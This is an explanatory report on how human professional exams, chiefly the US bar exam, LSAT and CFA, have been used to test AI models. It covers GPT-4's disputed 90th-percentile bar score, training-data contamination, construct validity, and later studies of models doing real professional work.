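# Human professional exams as tests of AI models

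## What professional exams measure in people, and what OpenAI reported for GPT-4

Professional exams are standardised tests that people take to enter occupations such as law, medicine or accounting. Since the early 2020s, researchers and AI companies have also given these exams to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In the best-known case, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, reported in March 2023 that its new model GPT-4 had passed a simulated US bar exam, the licensing exam for lawyers, with a score around the top 10% of test-takers. Many readers took this as a sign of what the model could do as a lawyer. That inference could fail because the score is inaccurate, because the comparison with human test-takers is inaccurate, or because a high score is a poor guide to legal work even if both are accurate.

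### A minimum standard for people with years of training

People who take a bar exam are already a select group. According to *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024), the typical applicant has at least seven years of education after high school, with four years for a first degree followed by law school. Most also pay for a preparation course. Roughly one in five still fail on their first attempt.

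The exam adds one check at the end of all this, and the people who write it describe that check narrowly. In November 2009 Susan Case was director of testing at the National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE), the non-profit that produces most US bar exam material. She wrote in the NCBE's journal, The Bar Examiner, that the exam tests whether candidates can apply their knowledge to the facts in front of them on the day. It does not try to predict how good they will be as lawyers, she wrote, unlike the LSAT, the US law school admission test, whose purpose is to predict later performance.

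Most US states use the same version, the Uniform Bar Exam (UBE). It takes 12 hours over two days and carries 400 points in three parts:

| Part | Points | Task | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 200 | 200 questions | 6 hours, or 1 minute 48 seconds a question |
| Essays | 120 | 6 questions | 3 hours, or 30 minutes a question |
| Performance test | 80 | 2 practical tasks | 3 hours, or 90 minutes a task |

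Most of the multiple-choice questions describe a short scenario and ask for its legal consequence. *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (Bommarito and Katz, 2022) reprints a sample in which a train has hit a man's car at an unguarded crossing, and the parties dispute whether the train sounded its whistle. A neighbour who was not there that day is willing to testify that the train always sounds it. The candidate has to decide whether the court may hear her testimony, choosing from four answers that each include a reason. The performance test is closer to office work, because the candidate drafts a document using background and reference material supplied with the test. In July 2022 both tasks were legal memos.

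The NCBE converts raw marks into scaled scores so that results can be compared between sittings even when one has harder questions. Each state sets its own pass mark. When OpenAI published its result, the pass marks ranged from 260 in states such as Alabama and Minnesota to 273 in Arizona, according to The Bar Examiner's *The Uniform Bar Examination (UBE)* for 2023. A score of 268 was enough to pass in New York, where the mark was 266, but not in Texas, where it was 270.

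These marks are policy decisions, and states revise them. Arizona lowered its mark to 270 in July 2023. Washington State went further, lowering its mark to 260 for February 2026. According to The Bar Examiner's 2025 edition of *The Uniform Bar Examination (UBE)*, it also opened admission to anyone who had scored between 260 and 265 there since July 2020. Those people became eligible without having to learn any more law. The UBE itself is now being replaced. Ten jurisdictions gave its successor, the NextGen UBE, in July 2026, with a scale of 500 to 750, and NCBE (2026) expects to extend it across the country over the following two years.

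### Pass marks and percentiles

A pass mark compares a score with a fixed standard, while a percentile compares it with other people's scores. The percentile is the percentage of a stated group, called the norm group, who scored lower. The same score can therefore have a different percentile if the norm group changes.

In 2023, for example, about 62% of the people who took the UBE in February scored below 270, compared with about 34% in July. A 270 was therefore at about the 62nd percentile in one norm group and the 34th in the other, even though both were scored on the same scale. These percentages come from adding up the score bands that The Bar Examiner published for that year.

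This is because many people who take the exam in February have taken it before. The Bar Examiner's *2025 Statistics Snapshot* (2026), which covers all US bar exams, reports that repeaters made up 61% of test-takers in February 2025 and 19% in July. Repeaters do worse: 39% of them passed that February, compared with 79% of first-time takers in July. Comparing a score only with the scores of people who passed would lower its percentile further. In Texas, the lowest passing score is 270, so a 270 would have a percentile of zero in that group.

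### What a score is evidence of

No one can directly observe a person's fitness to practise law. Psychologists use the word "construct" for an ability or trait like this that a test is meant to measure. Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, trace the standard vocabulary to a 1955 paper by the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, which distinguished several ways of checking a test.

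Criterion validity is the degree to which scores predict an outcome outside the test, such as performance at work. Content validity is the degree to which the questions represent the whole field the test is meant to cover. Construct validity is the degree to which people's scores differ mainly because they differ in the construct, or ability, that the testers claim to measure, rather than in something else, such as typing speed. Samuel Messick, a later testing theorist, argued that construct validity includes the other two as kinds of evidence for it.

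The distinctions matter because a test can do well on one count and badly on another. Alaa and colleagues use the example of a depression questionnaire. A version with questions almost entirely about sleep and appetite might predict psychiatrists' diagnoses fairly well, but it would still be a poor measure of depression because it would leave out low mood.

In this tradition, validity belongs to an inference drawn from a score, not to the test alone. An employer might infer from a 280 on the UBE that a candidate remembers a good deal of contract law, and also that she will handle a frightened client well. Evidence for the first inference does very little to support the second. Similarly, decades of results from law graduates support inferences about law graduates, but do very little to support inferences about a different kind of test-taker.

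Merritt, Curcio and Kaufman, in *Enhancing the Validity and Fairness of Lawyer Licensing*, point out that a two-day written bar exam cannot test whether someone can counsel clients, investigate facts or negotiate with an opponent. Case conceded in 2009 that the exam does not cover every skill a new lawyer needs, but defended it as a sample from which examiners infer that the candidate has a broader set. Though unproven, that inference is reasonable for people because law graduates have usually learned the tested and untested skills together.

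### Whether the scores predict people's work

Medicine has the harder outcome data, because hospitals record deaths. *The Relationship Between Licensing Examination Performance and the Outcomes of Care* (Norcini et al., 2014) examined 60,958 hospital stays for heart attack or congestive heart failure in Pennsylvania between 2003 and 2009. The 2,525 doctors in charge had all trained at medical schools abroad and had taken the clinical knowledge exam that forms one step of US medical licensing. After adjustment for how ill the patients were and for characteristics of the doctors and hospitals, each extra point on the exam was associated with a 0.2% lower death rate in hospital. A standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread, was about 20 points and corresponded to a 4% relative difference in the risk of death, or about 96 deaths among patients of the higher-scoring doctors for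 every 100 among similar patients of the lower-scoring ones. The study is observational, so some of the link may come from differences that the adjustment missed.

Law has no equivalent of the death rate, and Case doubted that anyone could run a proper study. Researchers would need an agreed measure of how well lawyers perform across very different jobs. They would also need to know how people who failed the exam would have done in practice, but those people never practise.

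In the most direct attempt, *Putting the Bar to the Test*, Scott, Goggin and colleagues contacted 1,414 lawyers who had recently joined Nevada's bar and got usable replies from 524. Each lawyer named two supervisors, two peers and a judge, whom the researchers asked to rate the lawyer from 1 to 5 on 26 skills, with a description of typical behaviour at each level. The researchers then compared the ratings with the lawyers' scores on their first attempt at the Nevada exam, which had the same multiple-choice section and performance test as the UBE but different essays.

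The link between scores and ratings was weak, and the total score on its own explained at most 12% of the variation in any group's ratings. With age, gender, race and time since the exam held constant, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with ratings about 4% higher from judges and 2% higher from supervisors, but with no difference in peers' ratings. The performance test is the part most like a lawyer's job, yet it predicted ratings less well than the multiple-choice questions and on its own explained no more than 3% of the variation.

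Scott and colleagues conclude that the exam does not meaningfully predict effectiveness as a lawyer, which is probably a little too strong. They calculate each change as a percentage of the scale's full 5 points, which makes any effect look small because the ratings bunched near the top. The lawyers also chose their own raters, and everyone in the sample had eventually passed, which hides any difference the exam makes among the weakest candidates. Still, the best figure in the study, 12% of the variation explained, amounts to a weak correlation of about 0.35, where 1 would be perfect prediction.

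The same paper reviews older evidence, which is mixed. A 2017 study of 7,256 Tennessee lawyers by Kinsler found that those who had passed on the second attempt were twice as likely to face professional discipline as those who had passed on the first. But discipline is a crude measure, since only about a quarter of 1% of US lawyers were disciplined in 2019. In 2021 Foster gave a mock multiple-choice exam to 16 practising attorneys, all with a "super lawyer" distinction. None of them would have passed, and those with the longest careers got the fewest answers right. The sample was small and the attorneys had nothing at stake, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the exam tracks legal skill closely.

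Nevada has since acted on such doubts. In May 2025, its Supreme Court approved a new licensing exam that includes supervised work with real clients (Weatherford, 2025, *Nevada's New Bar Exam Trades Rote Memorization for Real-World Lawyering*).

### OpenAI's results of March 2023

In December 2022, before GPT-4's release, Bommarito and Katz gave the multiple-choice part of the bar exam to GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model family behind the first ChatGPT. They ran 107 practice exams with different prompts and settings. The best combination got 50.3% of the questions right, compared with 25% for guessing and 68% for the average student. The model failed overall but reached the average passing rate in two subjects, evidence and torts (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence). Katz and colleagues later reported lower averages, 42% to 46%, across prompts and settings. Bommarito and Katz forecast in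 2022 that a model would pass within 18 months, and one did after about three.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains a table of 34 exams and contests, with scores for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 and, for most of them, a percentile that OpenAI estimated itself. The company did no training aimed at these exams. It acknowledged that GPT-4 had seen a minority of the questions during training, and it reported the lower of two scores, with and without those questions. A selection:

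| Exam | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam | 298 of 400 (~90th percentile) | 213 (~10th) |
| LSAT | 163 (~88th) | 149 (~40th) |
| GRE Verbal | 169 of 170 (~99th) | 154 (~63rd) |
| GRE Writing | 4 of 6 (~54th) | 4 (~54th) |
| AP Calculus BC | 4 of 5 (43rd–59th) | 1 (0th–7th) |
| AP English Literature | 2 of 5 (8th–22nd) | 2 (8th–22nd) |
| Codeforces rating | 392 (below 5th) | 260 (below 5th) |

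The GRE is an admission test for graduate school, the AP exams follow advanced high school courses, and Codeforces is a website for programming contests. Only the first row lists a licensing exam.

If the reported bar exam scores are right, GPT-4's 298 is 25 points above even Arizona's pass mark of 273, and GPT-3.5's 213 fails everywhere. The percentiles are harder to interpret because the table describes the comparison group only as "test-takers", and that group differs between exams. The bar exam percentile ranks the model among law graduates, the AP English Literature percentile among teenagers, and the Codeforces percentile among people who enter programming contests for fun.

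The widely noticed jump from the 10th percentile to the 90th was not typical of the whole table. GPT-4 did no better than its predecessor on GRE Writing or AP English Literature. Its programming results depended on the test. It solved 67% of the problems in HumanEval, a standard set of short coding tasks, but only 3 of 45 hard problems from Leetcode, a site where programmers practise for job interviews.

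OpenAI did not claim that GPT-4's exam scores carried over to work. The report's abstract calls the model "less capable than humans in many real-world scenarios" in the same sentence that announces its bar exam result. The report does not measure that gap the way it measures exam performance, but it lists limitations: the model invents facts, makes reasoning errors, can take in only a limited amount of text at once and does not learn from experience.

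## March 2023: Narayanan and Kapoor's two objections, and how they have held up

In the same month, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, published *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks: the wrong answer to the wrong question*, an essay in their newsletter AI Snake Oil that criticised OpenAI's use of these exams. They argued first that GPT-4's scores might be too high because the model had seen some of the questions in training, and second that even accurate scores would be poor evidence of how well a model would do a professional's job.

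### Memorised programming problems

"Contamination" is the presence of test questions, or close variants of them, in a model's training data. A contaminated model can answer correctly from memory, like a student who has seen a leaked exam.

The best evidence in the essay comes from Codeforces, because every programming problem there has a date. GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021, so it could have seen older problems but not newer ones. Horace He, a programmer, had already pointed out that GPT-4 solved 10 out of 10 easy problems from before 2021 and 0 out of 10 recent ones. Narayanan and Kapoor then tried easy problems from different points in 2021. GPT-4 regularly solved those from before 5 September and solved none from after 12 September. Problems in the same difficulty category are unlikely to have become much harder within a week, so memorization is by far the best explanation.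 When they gave GPT-4 just the title of a problem, it produced a link to the contest that was correct except that the round number was off by one, although it had no internet access.

OpenAI's own Codeforces result was not inflated in this way, because the company used recent contests, and GPT-4 did very badly on them. Narayanan and Kapoor were worried about the other exams, where nobody could cleanly sort the questions by date.

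Narayanan and Kapoor also looked for indirect signs of memorisation, such as sensitivity to wording. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell had changed details of a business school exam question in a way that would not fool a person, and ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, got it wrong. This was weaker evidence about GPT-4. A reader commented under the essay that GPT-4 had answered Mitchell's question correctly every time they tried it.

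### How OpenAI looked for contamination

OpenAI did check for contamination. It removed the spaces and symbols from each exam question, picked three 50-character strings at random and searched for them in the training data. If any of the three appeared there, OpenAI counted the question as contaminated and left it out of the second of its two scores for that exam.

Narayanan and Kapoor called this method "superficial and sloppy" because it would miss a question whose names and numbers had changed. Whether it does depends on how many changes there are. If a copy in the training data differs from the exam question in only one place, most 50-character strings will avoid that place, and the check will almost certainly find a match. If one character in every hundred differs, about half of the strings will contain a difference. All three sampled strings will contain one about one time in eight,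 and the check will then miss the copy. If the text differs at least once in every 50 characters, as it would after a thorough rewording, no string can match and the check will always miss it.

OpenAI conceded in its report that small differences could hide a match. It also had not checked the much smaller dataset it used to fine-tune the model after the main training, but thought contamination there was unlikely. Overall, it concluded that contamination had very little effect on the results.

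Narayanan and Kapoor suggested using embeddings to compare meaning instead. Embeddings represent texts as lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings are close together. But someone would still have to decide how similar is too similar. Narayanan and Kapoor thought there was no objective answer, since any two bar exam questions are arguably more like each other than like anything a lawyer does at work.

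### The bar exam's questions

The bar exam was a partial exception. Casetext, a legal technology company, and CodeX, Stanford's centre for legal informatics, had run it for OpenAI. Narayanan and Kapoor inferred from this, in a footnote, that the exam was a fresh one.

That was only half right. Katz and colleagues, who ran the test, took the essays and performance tasks from the July 2022 exam, ten months after GPT-4's training data ended. For the multiple-choice half, they used official questions from earlier exams, which anyone can buy from an authorised reseller. OpenAI checked every question on their behalf and found none in the training data.

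Given how the check works, this result makes straight copies unlikely but leaves paraphrases possible, for instance in online discussions of old questions. There is some reason to doubt that paraphrases explain much of the score. On the same multiple-choice questions GPT-4 got 75.7% right, while two versions of GPT-3.5 got 45% and 49%. Widely available paraphrases would probably have helped those models too, although larger models do tend to memorise more. The first objection was therefore a good reason to distrust OpenAI's table in general, but a weaker one for its most famous row. (Whether the graders marked GPT-4's essays properly is a different dispute.)

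### Exams written after the training data ended

The simplest way to rule out memorised questions is to use an exam that did not exist when the model was trained. The cleanest test of this kind uses the LSAT. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight models the official test from April 2025, which came out after the training data of all eight had ended. He also gave them ten older tests. Six of the models were large or mid-sized ones, and they got the following shares of questions right:

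| Model | April 2025 test (77 questions) | Older tests (1,037 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 100% | 97.2% |
| GPT-5 | 98.7% | 98.8% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 98.7% | 97.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.7% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.1% | 98.6% |
| QwQ-32B | 92.2% | 93.2% |

Each question on the new test is worth 1.3 percentage points, so none of these differences is much more than two questions. If the models had relied on remembering old questions, they should have done clearly worse on the new ones, as GPT-4 did on Codeforces, but they did not.

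Law school finals are closer to the written part of the bar exam. In spring 2025, professors at the University of Maryland gave eight of their exams to o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, and graded it on the same curve as their students. According to TaxProf Blog's *AI Gets Its First Law School A+s (And An A In Tax)* (2025), o3 got three A+s, an A, an A-, two B+s and a B. Three semesters earlier, GPT-4-turbo's grades ranged from D to B+.

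The professors repeated the experiment in spring 2026 with GPT-5.5, which got two A+s, a B+ and five grades in between. TaxProf Blog's *Is AI’s Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* (2026) reports that they thought this was no better than o3's results and possibly worse, though they allowed that eight exams might be too few to tell. Letter grades also leave little room to show improvement, since A+ is the highest grade. The 2025 grading was also not fully blind. Even so, a model that gets mostly A grades on new exams is not relying on leaked answers.

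The evidence from finance is less clear-cut. The Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) qualification for investment professionals has three levels, and GPT-3.5 failed practice versions of all of them. In *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams*, Patel, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested newer models on 980 paywalled practice questions, and all six reasoning models passed every level. The best scores were 97.6% at Level I, 94.3% at Level II, and 86.4% on multiple choice and 92.0% on written answers at Level III. The questions date from 2024 and 2025, but the researchers could not rule out that versions of them had leaked into the training data. They also used an AI model, o4-mini, to mark the written answers, and AI graders tend to favour long answers.

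There are few recent results for the bar exam itself. One comes from *AI Built for Law Outperforms ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini* (2026), a press release from Descrybe, which sells a legal AI system. In its test, ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini each missed between 13 and 23 of 200 multiple-choice questions, so each got at least 88% right. Descrybe's own product answered all 200 correctly, but the company has an obvious interest in the comparison, and it is unclear how new the questions were. No one seems to have published a model's score on the new NextGen UBE.

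Contamination can still inflate particular scores, and Narayanan and Kapoor were right to demand better checks. But the LSAT and Maryland results make it very hard to believe that today's models pass exams mainly because the questions were in their training data.

### Reasoning or resemblance

The second objection applies even to new exams. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that memorisation is a matter of degree. Even if a model has never seen a particular question, its training data is so large that the model has seen many similar ones, so it may need much shallower reasoning than a person would. Following the linguist Emily Bender, they concluded that tests designed for people lack construct validity when a model takes them. A model can memorise far more than a person cramming for an exam.

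Testing models on new exams does not solve this problem, because exam writers reuse the same kinds of question every year. An LSAT question from April 2025 has new details but a very familiar form.

Ku also switched off the phase in which GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 reason before answering. Their accuracy fell by up to 8 percentage points, mostly on logical reasoning questions, so some of their correct answers depended on working through the problem. But they still got about nine in ten questions right, and many of those answers could have come from quick pattern-matching of the sort that Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind. Two small models trained to imitate the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 got only 53% and 56% on the new test, so copying the style of good reasoning was evidently not enough to do well.

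Ku also found that changing the instructions and shuffling the answer options made almost no difference to the large models. This rules out some superficial tricks, such as favouring option A. It does not test Mitchell's point, because Ku did not reword the questions.

Narayanan and Kapoor also made a more specific prediction, that a model asked about "a new judicial decision" would not have much to draw on. Something close to this happened to o3 in Maryland. In 2024 the US Supreme Court had overruled Chevron, a 1984 decision that required courts to defer to government agencies' reasonable readings of unclear laws. The new ruling was not in o3's training data, and o3 answered the administrative law exam as if Chevron still stood. It got a B, its worst grade.

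The prediction was correct, but the model failed more because it lacked information than because it reasoned badly. A lawyer who had missed the ruling would have made the same mistake, and the professors planned to give later models any relevant new cases. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves pointed out that professionals can look things up at work.

Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that exam results give no evidence of deep reasoning looks too strong for current models. Their doubt that a score means the same thing for a model as for a person is harder to settle, and psychometricians have since studied the question.

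### Whether exams overweight knowledge

Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that professional exams put too much weight on subject knowledge, which is exactly what language models are good at, and too little on practical skills. This objection is separate from the one about resemblance because it could be true even if models reasoned just as people do. A well-read person's score on a trivia quiz would likewise overstate their practical skills.

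Narayanan and Kapoor had a good point about the exams, and critics of the bar exam had long made the same complaint. Their claim about the models has held up less well. The LSAT requires no legal knowledge, and models now answer almost every question on it correctly. In the CFA study, GPT-5 and Grok 4 made almost no errors in quantitative methods, where earlier models had been weak.

In several of these studies, models still have trouble applying rules to messy situations. The top models in Patel and colleagues' study got about 17% to 21% of the Level II ethics questions wrong, although there were only 24 questions. In one question, an analyst and his supervisor build an investment model for their own use. They show it to their employer, who does not need it, then sell it to another firm and disclose the sale. GPT-5 recalled the relevant professional standards but decided that both people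 had broken them. The official answer is that neither had, because they had kept the employer informed.

Results on written law exams are similar. *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025) compares models with the top human scorers on Indian legal exams. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat them on all four multiple-choice exams, by an average of 14 to 25 points on three of them. On three written papers marked by five lawyers, its total score averaged about 203 points, against 228 for the human answers. It matched the human answers on professional ethics but scored lower on court procedure and leading cases. Leading cases requires a lot of memorization, so a simple split between knowledge and skill does not fit these results either.

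*LEXAM* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 340 exams from the University of Zurich's law faculty. GPT-5 did best on the open questions, averaging 70.2 out of 100, and models struggled most where an answer needed several connected steps. The exams, from 2016 to 2023, were freely available online, so public access to the questions did not guarantee a high mark. The marks may be somewhat low, because three AI models graded each answer and the researchers kept the lowest grade.

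### Studies of actual work

Narayanan and Kapoor wanted researchers to measure real tasks instead, and above all to study professionals who use AI in their jobs. They also warned against trusting productivity figures without knowing what kind of work they reflected. For example, Microsoft had said that 40% of the code submitted by users of its AI assistant was unmodified AI output, but much of any company's code is routine text that programmers would otherwise copy and paste.

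In 2025, Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues published the kind of study Narayanan and Kapoor had asked for, a randomised trial in which law students did six realistic legal tasks. The students worked with o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, with Vincent AI, a legal tool that looks up sources, or with no AI. Both tools improved the quality of the work. They also raised productivity on most of the tasks, with significant gains of 34% to 140% for o1-preview and 38% to 115% for Vincent AI. Students using o1-preview handed in some invented material, while those using Vincent AI did so about as often as those without AI. Exam scores could not have revealed this difference, which matters a great deal when choosing a tool for a law firm.

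Other researchers compare models directly with professionals. OpenAI launched GDPval in September 2025 with tasks from 44 occupations, including some in law and finance. Experts compare a model's work on each task with a professional's, without knowing which is which. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.1, did at least as well as the professional in just under half of the comparisons. By December 2025 OpenAI was reporting 71% for its own GPT-5.2, and several generations of models have appeared since.

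In a Stanford study, 16 law professors answered 40 questions on contract law and then judged answers blind. They preferred the AI's answer to a colleague's in 75% of nearly 3,000 comparisons (Toohey, 2026, *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds*). The result is striking for teaching, but answering a self-contained question is still more like taking an exam than handling a client's case.

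For general office work, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports results on OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well models operate a computer. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes a task, while the company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes.

The most demanding standard comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tests models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Staff judge the results as they would a colleague's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives three reasons why ordinary benchmarks can mislead. Test designers often aim to distinguish new models from old ones rather than models from people, they favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train their models for the test, as a school might drill pupils for the SAT. In October 2026 the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra,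 each met 65% of Epoch's criteria on average.

A month later, Epoch tested six models, including the successors of both. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard expected of an employee. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, even though the two are roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmark results. An employer choosing between them on the index alone would have missed this difference in how well they did Epoch's work.

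But the result may not hold for other employers. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from eleven fields, including law, finance and chip design, and ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first. Two sets of realistic tasks thus ranked the same two models in opposite orders. Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to test real work has held up very well, but real work is too varied for any one test to show which model does it best.

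### Replacing professionals

The essay's dismissal of studies comparing professionals with AI is the part that has held up worst. Narayanan and Kapoor called these studies "misguided" because the idea that ChatGPT could replace professionals "remains far-fetched". They noted that automation had eliminated only one of the 270 jobs in the 1950 US census, elevator operator.

This was a fair judgement of ChatGPT in March 2023. It is much harder to defend for the models of late 2026, when law professors usually prefer an AI's answers to their colleagues' and Claude Fable 5.2 meets about four-fifths of Epoch's criteria. Epoch's results also count against the opposite view, since someone still has to check and finish the work of a model that never quite meets the standard. The census figure was never very reassuring, because an occupation can lose most of its jobs without disappearing.

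In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor still argue that benchmarks overstate how useful AI is in practice. They accept that AI will transform work, but expect this to take decades because organisations are slow to change how they operate. They also think that more and more human jobs will consist of directing and supervising AI systems.

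## 2023 to 2024: how GPT-4's bar exam percentile was calculated and recalculated

Narayanan and Kapoor disputed what GPT-4's exam scores meant. A separate dispute concerned whether its best-known result, the 90th percentile on the bar exam, was correct. It began in May 2023, when Eric Martínez, a doctoral student in cognitive science at MIT who also has a law degree, posted a recalculation that put GPT-4 at about the 68th percentile. He accepted the multiple-choice score but objected to OpenAI's choice of test-takers for comparison and to how the model's essays were graded.

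### The original study

Two law professors, Daniel Martin Katz and Michael Bommarito, gave GPT-4 the bar exam with Shang Gao and Pablo Arredondo of Casetext. GPT-4 averaged 75.7% on the multiple-choice half, compared with about 68% for students. It beat the student average in five of seven subjects, with the widest margin in evidence law (85% against 65%), and fell short in constitutional law and torts.

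For the written half, the researchers gave GPT-4 each part of a question separately, because this produced more detailed answers. Two of the authors, a law professor and a practising attorney, graded the answers out of 6. The essays averaged 4.2, with 4 generally a passing score, and ranged from 5.0 in evidence to 3.5 in civil procedure. GPT-4 made mistakes, for example, on how to distribute the assets of an invalid trust and on the Rule Against Perpetuities, a property rule that law students also find very hard.

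The points added up as follows:

| Part | GPT-4 | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 157 | 116 | 200 |
| Essays | 84 | 60 | 120 |
| Performance test | 56 | 37 | 80 |
| Total | 297 | 213 | 400 |

OpenAI reported 298, which is what GPT-4 gets with the best multiple-choice prompt instead of the average one.

### Where the 90th percentile came from

In March 2023, the National Conference of Bar Examiners published neither percentiles for the Uniform Bar Exam nor the score distributions needed to calculate them. Martínez (2024) pointed out in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* that OpenAI's report gave sources for its other percentiles but not for the bar exam percentile.

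OpenAI's bar exam percentiles for GPT-4 and ChatGPT most likely came from a footnote in the March 2023 draft by Katz and colleagues. Using an unnamed chart "from a recent exam administration", they put GPT-4's score as "approaching the 90th percentile" and ChatGPT's below the 10th. OpenAI's table listed these as "~90th" and "~10th". Katz's university, the Illinois Institute of Technology, also announced that GPT-4 had scored 75% "on the bar exam", enough for the 90th percentile, although the 75% was for multiple choice alone.

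The chart came from Illinois's exam of February 2019, according to Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023). Illinois did not adopt the UBE until July 2019. Before that it ran a similar exam of its own and, unusually, published percentile charts. Martínez compared the February chart with the latest one for a July exam, from 2018:

| Score | Percentile, February 2019 | Percentile, July 2018 |
|---|---|---|
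| 270 | 58th | 37th |
| 290 | 85th | 59th |
| 300 | 90th | 70th |
| 320 | 98th | 90th |

GPT-4's score of 298 is at about the 68th percentile on the July chart. The median score was about 264 on the February chart and 282 on the July one. The charts differ so much because most February candidates are retaking the exam.

The charts only approximate UBE percentiles, because the old Illinois exam was similar to the UBE in content and scoring but not identical.

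The same charts show that OpenAI's percentile for GPT-3.5 was also too high. Martínez put the older model at about the 2nd percentile on the February chart and the 1st on the July chart. GPT-4 therefore still scored about 67 percentile points higher than GPT-3.5 on the July chart, compared with 80 in OpenAI's table.

### The original authors' reply

Katz and Bommarito told Reuters in May 2023 that they stood by the 90th percentile figure. They called it conservative because they had excluded GPT-4's high essay scores and compared the model with candidates from before the Covid-19 pandemic, who may have learned more at law school than later ones.

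Neither reason justifies using a February exam. The July 2018 chart also predates the pandemic, and it puts GPT-4's score at the 68th percentile. Higher essay scores could have raised GPT-4's total, but it would have needed about 320 points to reach the 90th percentile in July. With the same multiple-choice score, it would have had to average about 4.9 out of 6 on the written half, instead of 4.2.

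Katz and colleagues also promised to correct "points of confusion and misunderstanding" in the final version of their paper, which came out in April 2024. Like the draft, the final version gives no overall percentile in its main text. It compares the 297 with the states' pass marks instead, which is a much safer comparison because the pass marks are public. It also lists Martínez's paper among its references.

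### Estimating a percentile among first-time candidates

Martínez thought that even the July chart overstated GPT-4's standing, because about 23% of July candidates nationally are repeaters. They score about 16 points lower on the multiple-choice half than first-time takers. Counting only first-time takers also avoids counting anyone more than once.

Nobody had published the distribution of first-time test takers' scores, so Martínez estimated it. He assumed the scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, which is fully described by its mean and standard deviation.

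First-time takers averaged 143.8 on the multiple-choice half. Examiners scale each state's written scores to have the same mean and standard deviation as its multiple-choice scores, according to The Bar Examiner's *The Testing Column*. Martínez therefore used 143.8 as the mean for the written half too, which gives a mean total score of 287.6.

He got the standard deviation, σ, from a pass mark and a pass rate. If x is the pass mark, μ is the mean and z is the number of standard deviations between them, then

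σ = (x − μ) / z

In a normal distribution, the pass rate determines z, the number of standard deviations from the mean to the pass mark. Martínez used New York, which has the most candidates and a pass mark of 266. The percentiles in his results correspond to a standard deviation (σ) of about 35. The formula gives that value if about 27% of New York's first-timers fail, because z is then about −0.61 and (266 − 287.6) / −0.61 ≈ 35.

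GPT-4's score of 298 is then (298 − 287.6) / 35, or about 0.3, standard deviations above the mean. About 62% of a normal distribution lies below that point, so GPT-4 is at the 62nd percentile.

This method combines a national mean with New York's pass rate, so σ will be off if New York's candidates are unusual. An error in σ hardly matters, though, because GPT-4's score is so close to the mean. A σ of 30 would put GPT-4 at the 64th percentile, and a σ of 40 at the 60th. An error in the mean would matter somewhat more, but even if the true mean were five points lower, GPT-4 would only be at about the 67th percentile.

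### Comparing GPT-4 with people who passed

Many readers took the 90th percentile as a comparison with lawyers, and people who fail the bar exam do not become lawyers. Martínez therefore made a second estimate that left out everyone who scored below 270, the most common pass mark.

Out of every 100 first-timers, about 31 score below 270 and 62 score below 298. That leaves 69 who pass, of whom 31 score lower than GPT-4:

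(0.62 − 0.31) / (1 − 0.31) ≈ 0.45

GPT-4 is thus at about the 45th percentile among people who passed, slightly below the middle. Martínez made similar estimates for each half of the exam, using a multiple-choice score of 158 and a written score of 140:

| Compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written half |
|---|---|---|---|
| July candidates (Illinois) | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-timers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
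| People who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The paper's abstract gives the 48th percentile among people who passed, not the 45th. In the paper's conversion table, the 48th percentile corresponds to a score of 300. The figure is probably left over from an earlier version, in which Martínez (2023) estimated the standard deviation from Illinois data and gave the 63rd percentile for first-time test takers and the 48th for people who passed.

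The 15th percentile figure for the written half is the least reliable in the table. Martínez removed everyone who scored below 135 on that half, as if they had all failed the exam. But a candidate with 130 on the written half and 150 on multiple choice has 280 points, which is enough to pass. Leaving such people out lowers GPT-4's percentile on the essays.

Martínez conceded in a footnote that the assumption was implausible, but argued that it would be right on average because an error on one half would be offset by an opposite error on the other. The errors don't offset each other, because the method underestimates GPT-4's percentile on both halves. For a given failure rate, removing exactly the lowest scorers on a half gives GPT-4 the lowest possible percentile on that half.

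The size of the error depends on how strongly scores on the two halves of the exam correlate. This report's rough calculation uses Martínez's mean and a standard deviation of 17.6 for each half, with an assumed correlation of 0.6, and excludes only people whose total is below 270. It puts GPT-4's written score at about the 21st percentile instead of the 15th, and its multiple-choice score at about the 71st instead of the 69th. The written score would be at about the 18th percentile with a correlation of 0.8, and about the 24th with a correlation of 0.4. GPT-4's essays still look weak compared with those of people who passed, but less weak than the published figure suggests.

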